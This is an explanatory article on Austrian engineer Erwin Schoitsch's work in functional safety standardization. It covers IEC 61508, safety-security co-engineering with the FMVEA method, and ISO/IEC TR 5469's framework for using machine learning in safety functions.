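# Erwin Schoitsch on dependable embedded systems and safety standards for AI

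## Schoitsch's career and his work through standards

Erwin Schoitsch is an Austrian engineer who works on computer systems whose failure can injure people, and on the international standards engineers use to judge whether such systems are safe. He has worked for the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology and its predecessors for more than fifty years. For decades he developed safety-related systems in industry and research. He formally retired in 2010 and has since worked for AIT as a freelancer, mainly on large European research projects such as AI4CSM, on AI for connected and shared cars, and AIMS5.0, on AI in manufacturing. He works mostly on standardization in these projects, taking their results to the committees that write standards and telling the projects which standards are being prepared.

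Schoitsch's committee work began before any of these projects. He has helped write IEC 61508, the basic international standard for functional safety, since work on it began in the 1980s, including the drafting of its third edition. The standard's publisher, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), develops information technology standards with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). In their joint committee on AI, he belongs to the working groups on trustworthiness and on computational approaches.

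A few terms recur throughout this work. *Dependability* covers safety, reliability, availability, security, maintainability and related properties. *Functional safety* is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly when people need it. A scanner that halts a robot when someone steps too close provides functional safety, and halting the robot is the *safety function*. A fence around the robot also protects people, but this isn't functional safety because it doesn't depend on such a system. IEC 61508 has four grades for safety functions, the *safety integrity levels* (SIL 1 to SIL 4), which set how rarely a function may fail dangerously; SIL 4 is the strictest. A *cyber-physical system*, such as a car's brake control, uses computers, sensors and actuators to monitor and change something in the physical world. A *system-of-systems* connects several systems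 that different operators run independently, and it can behave in ways that none of its parts does alone.

### EWICS, SAFECOMP and the DECSoS workshop

Besides the standards committees, Schoitsch works through a few European expert groups with overlapping membership. The European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems (EWICS) is a standing association despite its name, and its Technical Committee 7 (TC7) deals with reliability, safety and security. TC7 wrote guidelines that Redmill edited as a book, *Dependability of critical computer systems*. In 1979 TC7 founded SAFECOMP, an annual conference on the safety of computer systems. Sandro Bologna, one of the founders, recalled in *CFP* (2016), a message to a system safety mailing list, that they wanted industry and academia to meet over real problems, and that academics later predominated in the programme committee. Schoitsch gave the talk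 *The Key Messages of the Standard on Functional Safety* (2001) at a TC7 workshop in June 2001, and AIT's record of *SAFECOMP 2023* (2023) lists him as co-chair of the international programme committee.

Schoitsch has for many years led the working group on dependable embedded systems, or computers built into the machines they control, at the European Research Consortium for Informatics and Mathematics (ERCIM). He leads it with Amund Skavhaug of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. The two also chair DECSoS, a one-day workshop at SAFECOMP on dependable cyber-physical systems and systems-of-systems. According to the announcement in ERCIM News, the workshop began in 2006 and, unlike the main conference, concentrates on work in progress, with reports from European and national research projects especially welcome. Schoitsch reported that the 2011 workshop in Naples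 drew 25 people, while about 85 attended SAFECOMP as a whole.

That 2011 workshop already had a session on autonomous systems and robotics, well before machine learning reached DECSoS. The Trondheim programme in *11th International ERCIM/EWICS/ARTEMIS Workshop* (Schoitsch and Skavhaug, 2016) lists thirteen papers. One concerns autonomous driving and about half concern security, but no title mentions AI, machine learning or neural networks. The draft programme for Munich in *17th International Workshop* (Schoitsch and Skavhaug, 2022) has one such paper among ten, on testing deep neural networks against scattered faulty pixels. The Florence programme in *19th International Workshop* (Schoitsch and Skavhaug, 2024) opens with a paper on detecting and mitigating neural network errors, followed by a session on lane detection, delivery robots and wheelchairs that cross roads on their own.

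Schoitsch and Skavhaug (2026), in *21st International Workshop*, scheduled ten papers for Valencia in September 2026. Three name AI or machine learning in their titles, and they cover person detection by machine learning, threat rules derived from the cybersecurity article of the EU's AI Act, and the assurance of AI at sea. AI does not dominate the programme by this count, though titles are a crude measure, since a paper on automated driving can be about a trained network without naming one. The chairs also scheduled a half-hour plenary discussion called "Functional Safety and AI". The change in the questions researchers ask is more telling. The neural-network papers of 2022 and 2024 were about how networks go wrong, while the person-detection paper of 2026 treats a learned detector as the safety function itself, a much more demanding role.

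### Joining while the text is still open

Schoitsch concludes from his committee work that research projects should contribute to standards while committees are still drafting them, and that project partners have to stay on the committees after their funding ends.

Schoitsch and Niehaus wrote in *Strategic Agenda on Standardization for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) that a funded project generally lasts three to four years, while a standardization cycle takes five or more. Committees can use only mature results, and a project normally produces those at its end, when there is no time left to begin a cycle. A project that waits until its results are finished is therefore too late to contribute them, unless a relevant standard is already being revised.

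Schoitsch (2022) explained the standards procedure most fully in *Deliverable Report on Ethics and Environmental Requirements*, written for AI4CSM, where AIT was responsible for the work on standards. He described the numbered stages that ISO and IEC documents go through and noted where a project can still have an effect.

| Stage | What happens | What a project can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 00 Preliminary | A national committee sends in an idea, and the members decide whether to ballot on it | Start a new standard, which Schoitsch thought unlikely for AI4CSM |
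| 10 Proposal | National committees vote on opening the project; it fails if too few of them (five, in his example) delegate experts | Win its own national committee's support |
| 20 Preparatory | A working group writes and discusses working drafts | Shape the text, as a member of the group |
| 30 Committee | National committees comment and vote on a committee draft, sometimes on several in turn | Send comments through the national committee, and try the draft out in its own work |
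| 40 Enquiry | National committees vote within twelve weeks on a draft standard | The same, with the text nearer to final |
| 50 Approval | The final draft goes to a last vote | Correct wording only |
| 60 Publication | ISO or IEC sells the document | Apply it |
| 90 Review | After about five years the members revise, confirm or withdraw it | Join the revision, if there is one |

The preparatory stage matters most because the working group then writes the text that everyone else later comments on. This stage is closed to outsiders, and working drafts circulate only among the group's members. A national committee that sends no experts can eventually drop to observer status, which gives it access only to final documents. From the committee stage onwards, outsiders can influence the text through written comments from a national committee, which the working group must discuss and resolve. A late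 suggestion from a research project competes with all the other comments, which, Schoitsch wrote, sometimes filled more than 500 pages.

Each national committee, "China or Luxembourg" in Schoitsch's example, has one vote however many experts it sends, and its head of delegation casts it. Before a vote, the convenor, who leads the working group, must look for a solution the members can agree on, though agreement need not be unanimous. In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so a contributor who gets one word changed may change what manufacturers must do.

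Some standards projects are never completed. Schoitsch mentioned a proposal on swarm intelligence in the Internet of Things that the members abandoned at the preliminary stage, and a planned IEC standard on human factors and functional safety that ended at the preparatory stage, although its material went into other standards.

The standard that took Schoitsch longest was IEC 61508. He wrote that it took him more than ten years, with a long preliminary study before the official stages could begin. The third edition has been about as slow. In March 2015, at an IEC kick-off meeting, he presented *Proposals for IEC 61508-3 ED 3.0 Updates and Extensions* (2015), which listed additions to the software part of the standard, ranging from cybersecurity to certification while a system is running. In December 2022, nearly eight years later, he reported that the third edition was at the committee stage.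 It still had to go through the enquiry and approval stages.

The best evidence Schoitsch and Niehaus offered that early and patient participation works is the second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, which drew on two European research projects. DECOS contributed time-triggered architectures, in which components act at times fixed in advance, and a first consideration of security in a functional safety standard. MOGENTES contributed model-based testing and the automatic generation of test cases, which became recommended techniques for the higher safety integrity levels. These success stories come from participants, and AIT itself carried DECOS results into the committee. They establish that research can get into a standard this way, but Schoitsch and Niehaus gave no figures on whether the standard is better for it or how many other projects tried and failed.

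### Agendas, and a home for unfinished work

If people are expected to continue their work after the funding ends, someone has to organise and pay for it. Schoitsch has worked on this problem since 2007, when he joined the standardization working group of ARTEMIS, a European partnership of industry and public funders for research on embedded systems. He helped to write its first strategic agenda for standardization, which ARTEMIS printed in 2008. A support project called ProSE, which ran from 2008 to 2010, then produced a method for choosing what to standardize. A project using this method checks each candidate against 27 criteria, including technical maturity, market maturity and whether the candidate has clear promoters. It then ranks the candidates and looks for a suitable standards body. Meanwhile, the promoters improve the candidate and contact experts in that body.

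That method assumes one result and one standard. It did not fit the problem addressed by CP-SETIS, the two-year project behind the 2017 agenda. Engineers who develop a safety-critical system use many software tools, which have to exchange data. Schoitsch and Niehaus described developers as having to choose between home-made tool environments that are hard to maintain and dependence on a single vendor. Several research projects had proposed open specifications for the exchange, but the subject was too wide for any single standard, and different organisations already had usable standards for parts of it.

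The two authors therefore proposed a "multi-standard", a managed collection of existing standards, extensions to them, new specifications, and "bridges" that explain how the parts relate. A specification starts as "proposed". If a small team of experts finds that it fits the collection, it becomes "tracked", and its promoters have to supply the full text, use cases and, where appropriate, a prototype. It becomes a "candidate" after a successful evaluation and "adopted" if the stakeholders vote for it. Any part can separately go through the formal procedure at ISO, IEC or elsewhere, but some never need to.

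The forum that keeps the collection is central to Schoitsch's argument. Schoitsch and Niehaus held that the scheme could not work without a managing organisation to do the bookkeeping, supply evaluators and keep results available when a project closes. They did not want to found a new legal body for it. CP-SETIS approached the ARTEMIS industry association, the standards consortium OASIS and the telecommunications standards institute ETSI as possible hosts. This is a sensible answer to the problem of orphaned results, but it still depends on long-term commitment, from the host instead of the project partners.

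Schoitsch has played a smaller part in the wider research agendas. ARTEMIS was succeeded by ECSEL, a larger European partnership for electronic components and systems. He was one of eighteen contributors to the safety, security and reliability chapter of the industry's 2018 research agenda. That agenda directly affected funding policy because ECSEL based its official plan for the year, the *Multi-Annual Strategic Plan ("MASP") 2018* (2017), on it. The partnership has since become KDT and then the Chips Joint Undertaking (Chips JU). Three industry associations still coordinate the agenda, according to Chips JU's *Electronic Components and Systems*.

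### The Austrian committees

Countries vote on international standards and appoint the experts, so anyone who wants to take part has to start in their own country. Austria has two organisations for this. The electrotechnical association ÖVE covers the IEC and its European counterpart, and Austrian Standards International covers ISO. Their mirror committees, which match the international ones, choose the experts Austria sends. Schoitsch is a member of mirror committees at both organisations.

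Two of Schoitsch's talks linked Austrian and international standards work. In December 2018 he presented *Safety & Security Industrial Viewpoint (ÖVE MR65 AG1)* (2018), written with Ernst Schober, to an IEC working group on safety and security. It gave the view of an Austrian group. In *AI in Automotive Standardization* (2021), he told the Austrian group on AI what ISO and IEC were doing about cars. That group, Working Group 001 42, sends experts to European and international work so that others take Austrian interests into account, according to Austrian Standards in *AI, standards and developments of tomorrow*.

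### Who can afford to attend

One objection to working through standards is that consensus among dozens of countries is slow, and the people who shape the text are those whose employers can pay them to attend the meetings. This favours large companies, which can fund years of attendance, over university groups, small firms and consumer associations, which mostly cannot.

Schoitsch acknowledged that participation was "very demanding". Some of the groups revising the car industry's safety standards met every week or every two weeks, and Europeans could have to join at five in the morning, or from eleven at night until three. Committees also divide large documents among teams, which adds to the work. One document on AI in road vehicles had nine sub-teams, and AI4CSM partners took part in seven. Each country has one vote, which protects Luxembourg against China in a ballot, but the rule doesn't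 help small firms against large ones, and it applies only after the working group has written its draft. Several experts from one country may sit in the same group, although the organisers of some meetings on car safety had to limit the size of delegations.

Schoitsch has a partial answer to the slowness of standards work. When a subject is not ready for a full standard, committees can issue a Technical Report, a Technical Specification or a Publicly Available Specification. The groups preparing the next car safety standard used reports and specifications of this kind for several new topics. These documents carry less authority than a full standard. A Technical Report cannot contain requirements, so it does not oblige manufacturers to change anything. The documents are faster to produce, but Schoitsch still gave three years as typical for a Technical Specification.

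He has no comparable answer on cost. His own career suggests that the continuity he asks for depends in practice on one experienced person staying on the committee while the projects that pay for the work change. That arrangement is fragile, and few researchers have an employer or a career that allows it. The European Union has recognised at least part of the difficulty. The organisers of STAND4EU, an EU project that ended in 2024, wrote in CORDIS's *Boosting the Exploitation of Standardisation Inputs from European Projects* that the rules of standards-making are sometimes at odds with the culture of research. A later project with similar aims, StandICT.eu 2029, offers fellowships worth 4.2 million euros in total to more than 300 experts, according to CORDIS. That averages less than 14,000 euros each, which is useful for travel and some weeks of drafting but would fund very little of a commitment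 like the ten years Schoitsch spent on IEC 61508.

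## Why he wants safety and security engineered together

In 2015, Schoitsch proposed additions to IEC 61508 that included cybersecurity. By then he and his colleagues at AIT were already arguing for co-engineering, in which engineers analyse and design for safety and security in one coordinated process. Safety here means protecting people from harm, and security means protecting a system from deliberate attack. The two fields developed with separate experts, methods and standards.

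Schoitsch's argument starts from the fact that controllers that once stood alone now exchange data with other machines, so an intruder can change what they do. In ERCIM News, Schmittner, Ma, Schoitsch and a fourth colleague at AIT described modern cars as "networked computers on wheels", exposed to the attacks that have long affected office computers.

A safety analysis that counts only faults and errors will miss these attacks. It examines which parts can break and how often, but an attacker doesn't need a broken part and doesn't strike at random. In *Security Application of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)* (Schmittner, Gruber and colleagues, 2014), Schoitsch and his co-authors warned that engineers without a combined approach could overlook security weaknesses that lead to accidents. They found only a few security requirements in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, while most security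 standards dealt with business computers.

The reason to engineer safety and security together, rather than just add a security check to safety work, is that a measure that serves one can harm the other. Designers often duplicate components so that one can fail safely, but the extra components give attackers more targets. Software updates cause another conflict. Security measures need frequent updates because attackers keep learning, but a safety assessment applies to the system the assessors examined. An engineer may therefore have to choose between running patched software that nobody has assessed for safety and leaving the weakness open.

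### Connected parts with different owners

These difficulties grow in a system-of-systems. Schoitsch and Skavhaug (2014) wrote in *Introduction*, their preface to that year's DECSoS papers, that cooperation between systems and the interplay of safety and security made verification and certification harder. Testing each part separately can miss behaviour that emerges only when the parts work together.

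In *Smart Systems Everywhere* (2018), Schoitsch described an attack on the Internet of Things, the network of everyday devices that communicate without human help. Attackers took over some 5,000 devices on a university campus, including vending machines and smart light bulbs, and made them send constant requests to seafood websites. The combined traffic slowed the whole university network. Schoitsch blamed the university's failure to separate the parts of its network.

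Damage can also spread between systems that depend on each other. Schoitsch also cited the cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid, on which many other services depend. In Industry 4.0, the networking of factories and their suppliers, one company may run a machine while another maintains it remotely over a third company's mobile network. None of them can analyse the whole system alone or order the others to change their parts.

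### The Austrian hotel

Schoitsch's most concrete example is a hotel in the Austrian Alps. In his 2018 account, ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, blocked access to all the rooms. The owner could not reprogram the locks in time and paid 1,200 dollars. Guests could still get out of their rooms, because fire safety requires the doors to open from inside without a key.

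News reports from 2017 confirm the attack but disagree about its effects. Morris (2017), in *Hackers Hijack Hotel's Smart Locks, Demand Ransom*, put the ransom at 1,500 euros and reported that guests could not enter their rooms. A New York Times article, *Hackers Use New Tactic at Austrian Hotel*, reported that about a dozen guests were locked out and that the hackers demanded two bitcoins, or about 1,800 dollars. The hotel's managing director, Christoph Brandstätter, then denied that anyone had been locked in or out, according to IBTimes UK. He said the hotel had been unable to issue new key cards for one day and that guests had hardly noticed. Schoitsch was right that nobody was trapped. His claim that the attack blocked every room is doubtful, and none of these reports gives his figure of 1,200 dollars.

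The example shows how safety and security can conflict. When a door's electronics fail, it should stay shut to keep thieves out but open to let people escape a fire. Hotel locks meet both needs by staying locked from the outside and opening from the inside. But an ordinary fire rule protected the guests, and it worked because the way out didn't depend on the hotel's computers. The case supports keeping safety functions off the network at least as much as it supports engineering safety and security together. Brandstätter drew a similar lesson and planned to return to mechanical keys.

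A moving car has no equally simple safe state. Schoitsch worried about ransomware that activates at high speed and threatens to kill the passengers unless they pay. He presented this as a risk and did not report an actual case.

### Analysing a failure and an attack together

The 2014 paper extends *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), a method that the US Department of Defense developed in the 1950s. Engineers using FMEA divide a system into components and list the ways each can fail (its failure modes). For each mode, they work out the effects, grade the severity, look for causes and, where they can, estimate the frequency.

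Schmittner and colleagues added a parallel chain for attacks and called the result FMVEA, with the V for vulnerabilities. A vulnerability, such as a connection that does not check who is sending, takes the place of the failure's cause. It does no harm until a *threat agent*, such as a hacker or a disloyal employee, exploits it. The *threat mode* is the manner of attack, and analysts choose it from six general kinds:

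- posing as someone else
- altering data
- making actions impossible to trace to the person responsible
- reading restricted data
- blocking a service
- gaining higher access rights

Failures and attacks then go through the same analysis of effects and severity.

The authors tried the method on an engine test stand. Measuring devices on the stand take their settings from a local control panel and report their own condition to a remote maintenance system over a mobile network. The published example table contains only attacks. The table below compares one of them with a hypothetical failure that has the same outcome.

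| Step | Hypothetical failure | Attack from the 2014 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Cause or vulnerability | Defective memory in a measuring device | No check of the device's identity on the local connection |
| Trigger | Random breakdown | An insider or a hacker with physical access |
| Mode | The device confirms new settings without storing them | The attacker poses as the device |
| Immediate effect | The old settings stay in force | The attacker intercepts the new settings and confirms them to the panel |
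| Effect on the system | Devices on one stand work to incompatible settings | The same |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Likelihood | Failure rate of the memory | Score of 8 for the insider, 7 for the hacker |

The severity is catastrophic because the stand tilts the engine to test its lubrication in curves, and a device running a different measuring cycle at that moment could destroy both the engine and the stand.

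For the likelihood of an attack, analysts give four properties one to three points each and add them up:

*attack score = (reachability + unusualness) + (motivation + capability)*

Reachability is highest for a system on a public network. Unusualness, despite its name, is highest for standard components, since more attackers know them. The local connection scores 2 on each. The insider is highly motivated but has little technical skill, so he scores 3 for motivation and 1 for skill, which brings the total to 8. The hacker scores 1 for motivation and 2 for skill, for a total of 7.

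Adding the scores is a weak point, because an attacker's skill can then make up for a missing precondition that ought to rule the attack out. This attack requires physical access to the stand, which an employee has and a distant hacker does not, yet their scores differ by one point. The authors warned that they had not calibrated the scores against failure probabilities, so an 8 cannot be compared with the failure rate of a memory chip. They also had little attack data. One experiment with decoy industrial systems had recorded 39 attacks in 28 days, and they advised taking such results "with a pinch of salt".

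FMVEA also examines one cause at a time, so it can miss multi-stage attacks. In the published example, the theft of login details rates as "insignificant", although the authors noted that a thief could use them for further attacks. The example table has no column for the side effects of a countermeasure, so it doesn't help with conflicts between safety and security measures, which are the main reason for co-engineering. The method is most useful early in a design, as the authors recommended, when a team needs a list of what could go wrong more than exact numbers.

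### From research projects to car standards

The 2014 paper called for a standard that gives safety and security equal weight. The car industry mostly chose separate standards, with agreed points at which safety and security engineers exchange information. AIT belonged to the task group that wrote an annex setting out these points for the second edition of ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles.

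Two European research projects, AQUAS and AMASS, were to take this further. When AQUAS was about to start in 2017, Schmittner, Ma and colleagues wrote that it would study the interaction points. AMASS was to find an efficient, model-based way to assure safety, security, reliability and availability together. Their article has no results from either project. It reports that AIT had demonstrated co-engineering on a hybrid powertrain control system in an earlier project, EMC2, but gives no figures on what the method found or saved. Schoitsch's 2022 report for AI4CSM mentions a third project, SECREDAS, only as the origin of a standards proposal on communication stations for intelligent transport.

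The main security standard for cars is ISO/SAE 21434. ISO and the engineering society SAE International published it in 2021, and it covers cybersecurity risks from a vehicle's concept to its decommissioning. Schoitsch called the 2021 text a second edition, but ISO's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) lists it as the first. He may have called it the second because it replaced an older SAE guideline, J3061.

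Two United Nations regulations put legal pressure on manufacturers to do this work. Regulation 155 requires a cybersecurity management system, and Regulation 156 requires one for software updates. The UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that Regulation 155 has applied in the EU to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024. The agency's assessors audit the manufacturer's management systems and conduct interviews. Only vehicle manufacturers can obtain approval under Regulation 155, but they must show that they control the risks their suppliers introduce.

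This partly solves the problem of different owners, because one company has to answer for the whole supply chain. But that company doesn't control the roadside equipment or outside services a car connects to. According to Krzeszewski's *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* (2025), the second edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will not cover external systems either, though it will refer to standards that do. Krzeszewski, a co-convener of the working group, expected development to begin in 2026 and take at least three years.

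Schoitsch wrote that the committee had to finish ISO/SAE 21434 in time for Regulation 155 and therefore left out some topics, including cybersecurity assurance levels, which set how rigorous the security work must be. In December 2025, more than four years after the standard appeared, the engineering company HORIBA MIRA wrote in *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* that the separate specification on these levels was still awaiting a ballot.

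The drafters of ISO/TS 5083, on the safety of automated driving, came closer to the approach proposed in the 2014 paper. They decided to cover cybersecurity in each relevant clause instead of in a separate chapter, and set up a task force to keep the clauses consistent. Safety engineers therefore find possible attacks alongside possible faults in those clauses, though security specialists have no single chapter to check.

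### The case for separate assurance

Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), at the University of York, argued for keeping the two disciplines separate. In *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, they proposed that safety and security specialists each do their own assurance, which means showing with evidence that a risk is acceptable. The specialists would exchange information at agreed *synchronisation points* throughout the system's life.

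Their main reason is that the two kinds of risk have no common measure. Safety engineers try to prevent deaths and are cautious about any risk. Security specialists more often weigh a risk against the benefits of accepting it, and they face opponents who adapt. A safety case can also stand until the system or its use changes substantially, whereas a newly discovered vulnerability can undermine a security argument overnight. Johnson and colleagues objected that safety methods extended to cover security discard much of the security information, and suggested that ignoring these differences may be why no combined method had been widely adopted. This criticism applies quite well to FMVEA, whose scores are uncalibrated and which gives stolen login details a low rating.

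Under the York framework, the specialists first agree on a common vocabulary. Each side then does its own analysis by its usual methods, and the two sides link their findings, for example by recording that a security weakness could cause a particular hazard. A second part of the framework deals with confidence in the results, which can suffer from poor training or badly organised teams. The case study began with 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 and 21 from Common Criteria, a widely used security standard.

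Separate assurance is weak because specialists have to know what the other side needs to be told. A security team may add an identity check to a control link without realising that the delay matters for an emergency stop, and a later meeting will not help if nobody thinks to mention it. Johnson and colleagues recognised part of this problem. They regarded the synchronisation points already in aviation and medical standards as the bare minimum, and wrote that adding more requires understanding what to exchange and when.

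Engineers in industry are still working on combined analysis. In *An Integrated Failure and Threat Mode and Effect Analysis (FTMEA) Framework*, Armato, Khatun and Fischer (2026) proposed a version for car chips at Bosch. They try to quantify the correlation between failures and threats, which FMVEA left uncalibrated, by adding numerical factors. The proposal is new and isn't evidence that combined analysis is widely adopted.

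The interaction points AIT helped to write into ISO 26262 are much like York's synchronisation points, so the two positions differ mainly on whether one analysis should cover both kinds of risk. A fair test would be to give the same design to several teams, some using a combined analysis and others working separately with synchronisation points. The organisers would count the dangerous attacks each team found, the conflicts it caught before they became expensive to fix, and the hours it spent. They would then release a series of security patches and measure how long each team took to install them with a valid safety case. The 2014 and 2020 papers contain only examples worked by the methods' own developers, which show that a method can be used but not that teams find more with it than with its rival. Until someone runs such a comparison, the sensible arrangement is a combined analysis early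 in the design, followed by separate assurance with frequent exchanges, because security arguments will have to change far more often than safety arguments.

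## Whether machine learning can carry a safety function

A security patch calls a safety case into question because it changes software that assessors have already examined. Machine learning raises a more basic difficulty because there may be little for assessors to examine. To make a machine recognise people, a developer runs an algorithm on thousands of pictures with and without people instead of writing rules. The algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model, its *parameters*, until the model's answers are mostly right. The model is often a *neural network*, which can have millions of parameters or far more.

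Schoitsch argued in 2018 that autonomous systems differ from earlier information technology because they make decisions from data, often through neural networks, and predicting how dependable those decisions will be is "not possible today or difficult to prove". He wrote that existing standards and certification procedures did not fit such systems and had to be rethought. *Trustworthy Smart Autonomous Systems-of-Systems* (2021) argues that engineers could at least analyse the predictable, deterministic algorithms of earlier technology, whereas nobody can explain the decisions of deep learning, which uses networks with many layers.

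If it is "not possible" to establish how dependable a learned decision is, no trained model should have a safety function. If dependability is only "difficult to prove", engineers need to know what evidence would be enough, and standards committees have worked mostly on that question.

### What IEC 61508 requires

Under IEC 61508, engineers identify the situations that could kill or injure people and assess the risk of each. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) explains that *random* failures happen when hardware breaks, and that engineers have to calculate their probability and keep it below a limit. *Systematic* failures come from mistakes in design or manufacture and recur whenever the same conditions do. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic. Engineers control them by writing down what the software must do, tracing each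 requirement to the code and to a test, and using stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels.

For a safety function in continuous use, SIL 3 allows fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. A short calculation, offered as an illustration and not taken from Schoitsch, shows why testing alone cannot establish such a figure. Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. Its chance of running for *T* hours without a dangerous failure is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁷, the test must be so long that a system with exactly that rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

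*e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁷ hours*

That is about 3,400 years. A thousand identical systems running in parallel would need 3.4 years, provided none failed. A single dangerous failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 × 10⁷ hours. Strictly speaking, any change to the system would mean starting the count again from zero.

Conventional software couldn't pass this test either. Assessors accept it because a disciplined development process gives them good reason to expect that it works, and testing then confirms or refutes that expectation. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, call this expectation a strong "prior", the statistical term for a belief held before seeing the test results. Assessors have a weaker prior for a trained network, so they need more evidence from testing, and the calculation shows how little testing can prove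 by itself.

### Why a trained network fits badly

SC 42, the joint AI committee of ISO and IEC, examined the problem in Technical Report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, published in January 2024. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged in June 2024 under the same title.

Most of the difficulties in the report come from the lack of a specification. Training pictures take its place, so there is no written requirement such as "detect a kneeling person" that an assessor could trace to a piece of the network. Engineers also cannot check safety measures separately. In ordinary software each hazard has its own countermeasure and test, but adding pictures to fix one weakness in a network can affect how it handles another hazard. Established test methods are also much less effective, because they rely on some correspondence between the structure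 of the problem and the structure of the code.

A network can also become unsafe without changing. One example in TR 5469 is a model that judges how close a worker may come to a machine. If the operator later runs the machine faster, the distances the model accepts are too short, although the sensor readings look the same.

A trained network is often deterministic too, so Schoitsch's contrast with deterministic algorithms needs correcting. The network gives the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same picture, but nobody can say in advance what it will answer when the picture is slightly different. Tiny alterations can change the result completely, and researchers have done this in the physical world by putting stickers on objects.

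In 2018 Schoitsch reported an idea from the semiconductor industry. Manufacturers would train a network, validate it and then put it into silicon, where it would act like a basic instinct or "reflex". The advantage is that the network assessors examined is the one that runs. The idea also agrees with TR 5469, whose classification allows learning to continue during use only where the AI cannot affect safety. But a frozen network can't adapt when the machine speeds up or someone fits a new camera, and correcting a flaw may mean replacing the chip.

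In machine learning, "validation" is a step during training in which developers check whether the model has settled enough for them to stop, whereas in functional safety it means showing that the finished system is safe in its intended use. A chip preserves whatever the network learned, including its mistakes, so the reflex can be trusted only as far as it has been validated in the second, harder sense.

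### Classes of technology and levels of use

Schoitsch described a draft of TR 5469 in his 2022 report for AI4CSM. The trustworthiness group of SC 42, to which he belongs, was writing the draft with the team that maintains the software part of IEC 61508. He wrote that engineers needed guidance on which kinds of AI they could use in which circumstances, because accepted methods could not produce safety evidence for neural networks.

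The drafters sorted AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology, such as a simple formula whose parameters an engineer sets by hand, with existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II technology, but additional methods can make up for what they lack. No known methods can do this for Class III technology. One product may contain several classes. For example, the program libraries that run a network can be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

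The drafters also defined six usage levels by how close the AI comes to the safety function. The table gives the published version's result for each pairing.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, can make decisions automatically | Existing standards | Existing concepts plus additional requirements | No suitable methods known |
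| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, makes no such decisions (e.g. diagnostics) | Existing standards | As above | No suitable methods known |
| B1 | Development tool only; the function developed with it can decide automatically | Existing standards | As above | No suitable methods known |
| B2 | Development tool only; the function developed with it cannot | Existing standards | As above | No suitable methods known |
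| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | Existing standards | As above | No suitable methods known |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | Existing standards | Existing standards | Existing standards |

The classes and levels are essentially those in Schoitsch's account of the draft, though the published text is more qualified in places. For example, he illustrated A2 with "uncritical diagnostics", while the published text has a note that the assessment can change if the system's safety depends on the diagnosis.

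Schoitsch warned that the draft was only information for research. He soon presented the wider subject to practitioners in two talks. He gave *High Noon in AI Standardization* to a functional safety group in Graz in March 2023 and, nine days later in Vienna, *AI all-überall*, an overview of standards work for trustworthy and safe AI.

### One person detector in two roles

A factory robot might have a camera and a neural network that recognises people. In the first design, the network itself stops the robot when somebody comes near. It makes an automatic decision inside the safety function, so the usage level is A1. If the developers can find enough additional methods to show that it is safe, the network is Class II. Otherwise it is Class III, and TR 5469 offers no way to justify the design.

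Suppose the developers aim for Class II. TR 5469 lists four checks on the test data. Every dangerous situation in the hazard analysis must have matching data, the data must cover reasonable variations of each situation, there must be enough data with enough diversity, and the results must stay stable under small changes. If a worker might kneel to pick up a dropped part, the developers need pictures of kneeling people in different clothes, in poor light and half hidden by the robot's arm, and the network must still recognise them when the picture gets a little darker.

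The number of pictures needed depends on the failure rate the test must demonstrate. In the earlier example, if people approach the robot ten times an hour, SIL 3 allows fewer than one missed person in 100 million approaches. A test without a single miss would need about 300 million independent approaches. SIL 1, the least strict level, would require three million. Testing on stored pictures is much faster than waiting beside the robot, but ten thousand frames of one worker on one afternoon don't count as ten thousand independent approaches.

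In the second design, a conventional laser scanner stops the robot, and the network only slows the robot when it detects someone approaching. If the network misses a person, the scanner still stops the robot. The network therefore affects only how often the scanner has to intervene, which puts the network at level C. Engineers can assess the scanner under existing standards. But a Class III network would have no approved route at level C, so the developers would have to separate it from the safety function thoroughly enough to reach level D.

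Engineers can easily lose the benefit of this arrangement by accident. The scanner has to detect a person far enough away for a robot moving at full speed to stop in time. If they shorten that distance because they expect the network to have slowed the robot already, the robot can hit a person the network misses, and the network counts as A1 again.

The guard also has a drawback. A simple scanner stops the robot for a trolley as well as for a worker, and telling them apart is a main reason for wanting a network. The solution isn't new, either. *AI at work* (2021) found that an earlier ISO/IEC report on trustworthy AI recommended only classic devices such as light barriers for safety-critical functions. A human supervisor is a less reliable guard. The drafters of TR 5469 gave the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice, doesn't understand why the automated car is going so slowly,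 and takes over.

### How much of the problem is new

Schoitsch attributed the difficulty mainly to how these systems make decisions. Nolte and colleagues, who work at TU Braunschweig and at companies including Mercedes-Benz and Infineon, attribute much of it to the environment in which the systems operate, because a vehicle on public roads will meet situations its designers did not foresee, whether they programmed it or trained it.

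Their main example is a pedestrian standing out of sight between parked cars. If the specification doesn't mention hidden areas, hand-written software may drive past them too fast, just as a trained model may. Ordinary safety analysis can find this gap before anyone chooses a technology. If the designers then choose a trained model, the finding becomes a requirement that its data include labelled hidden areas.

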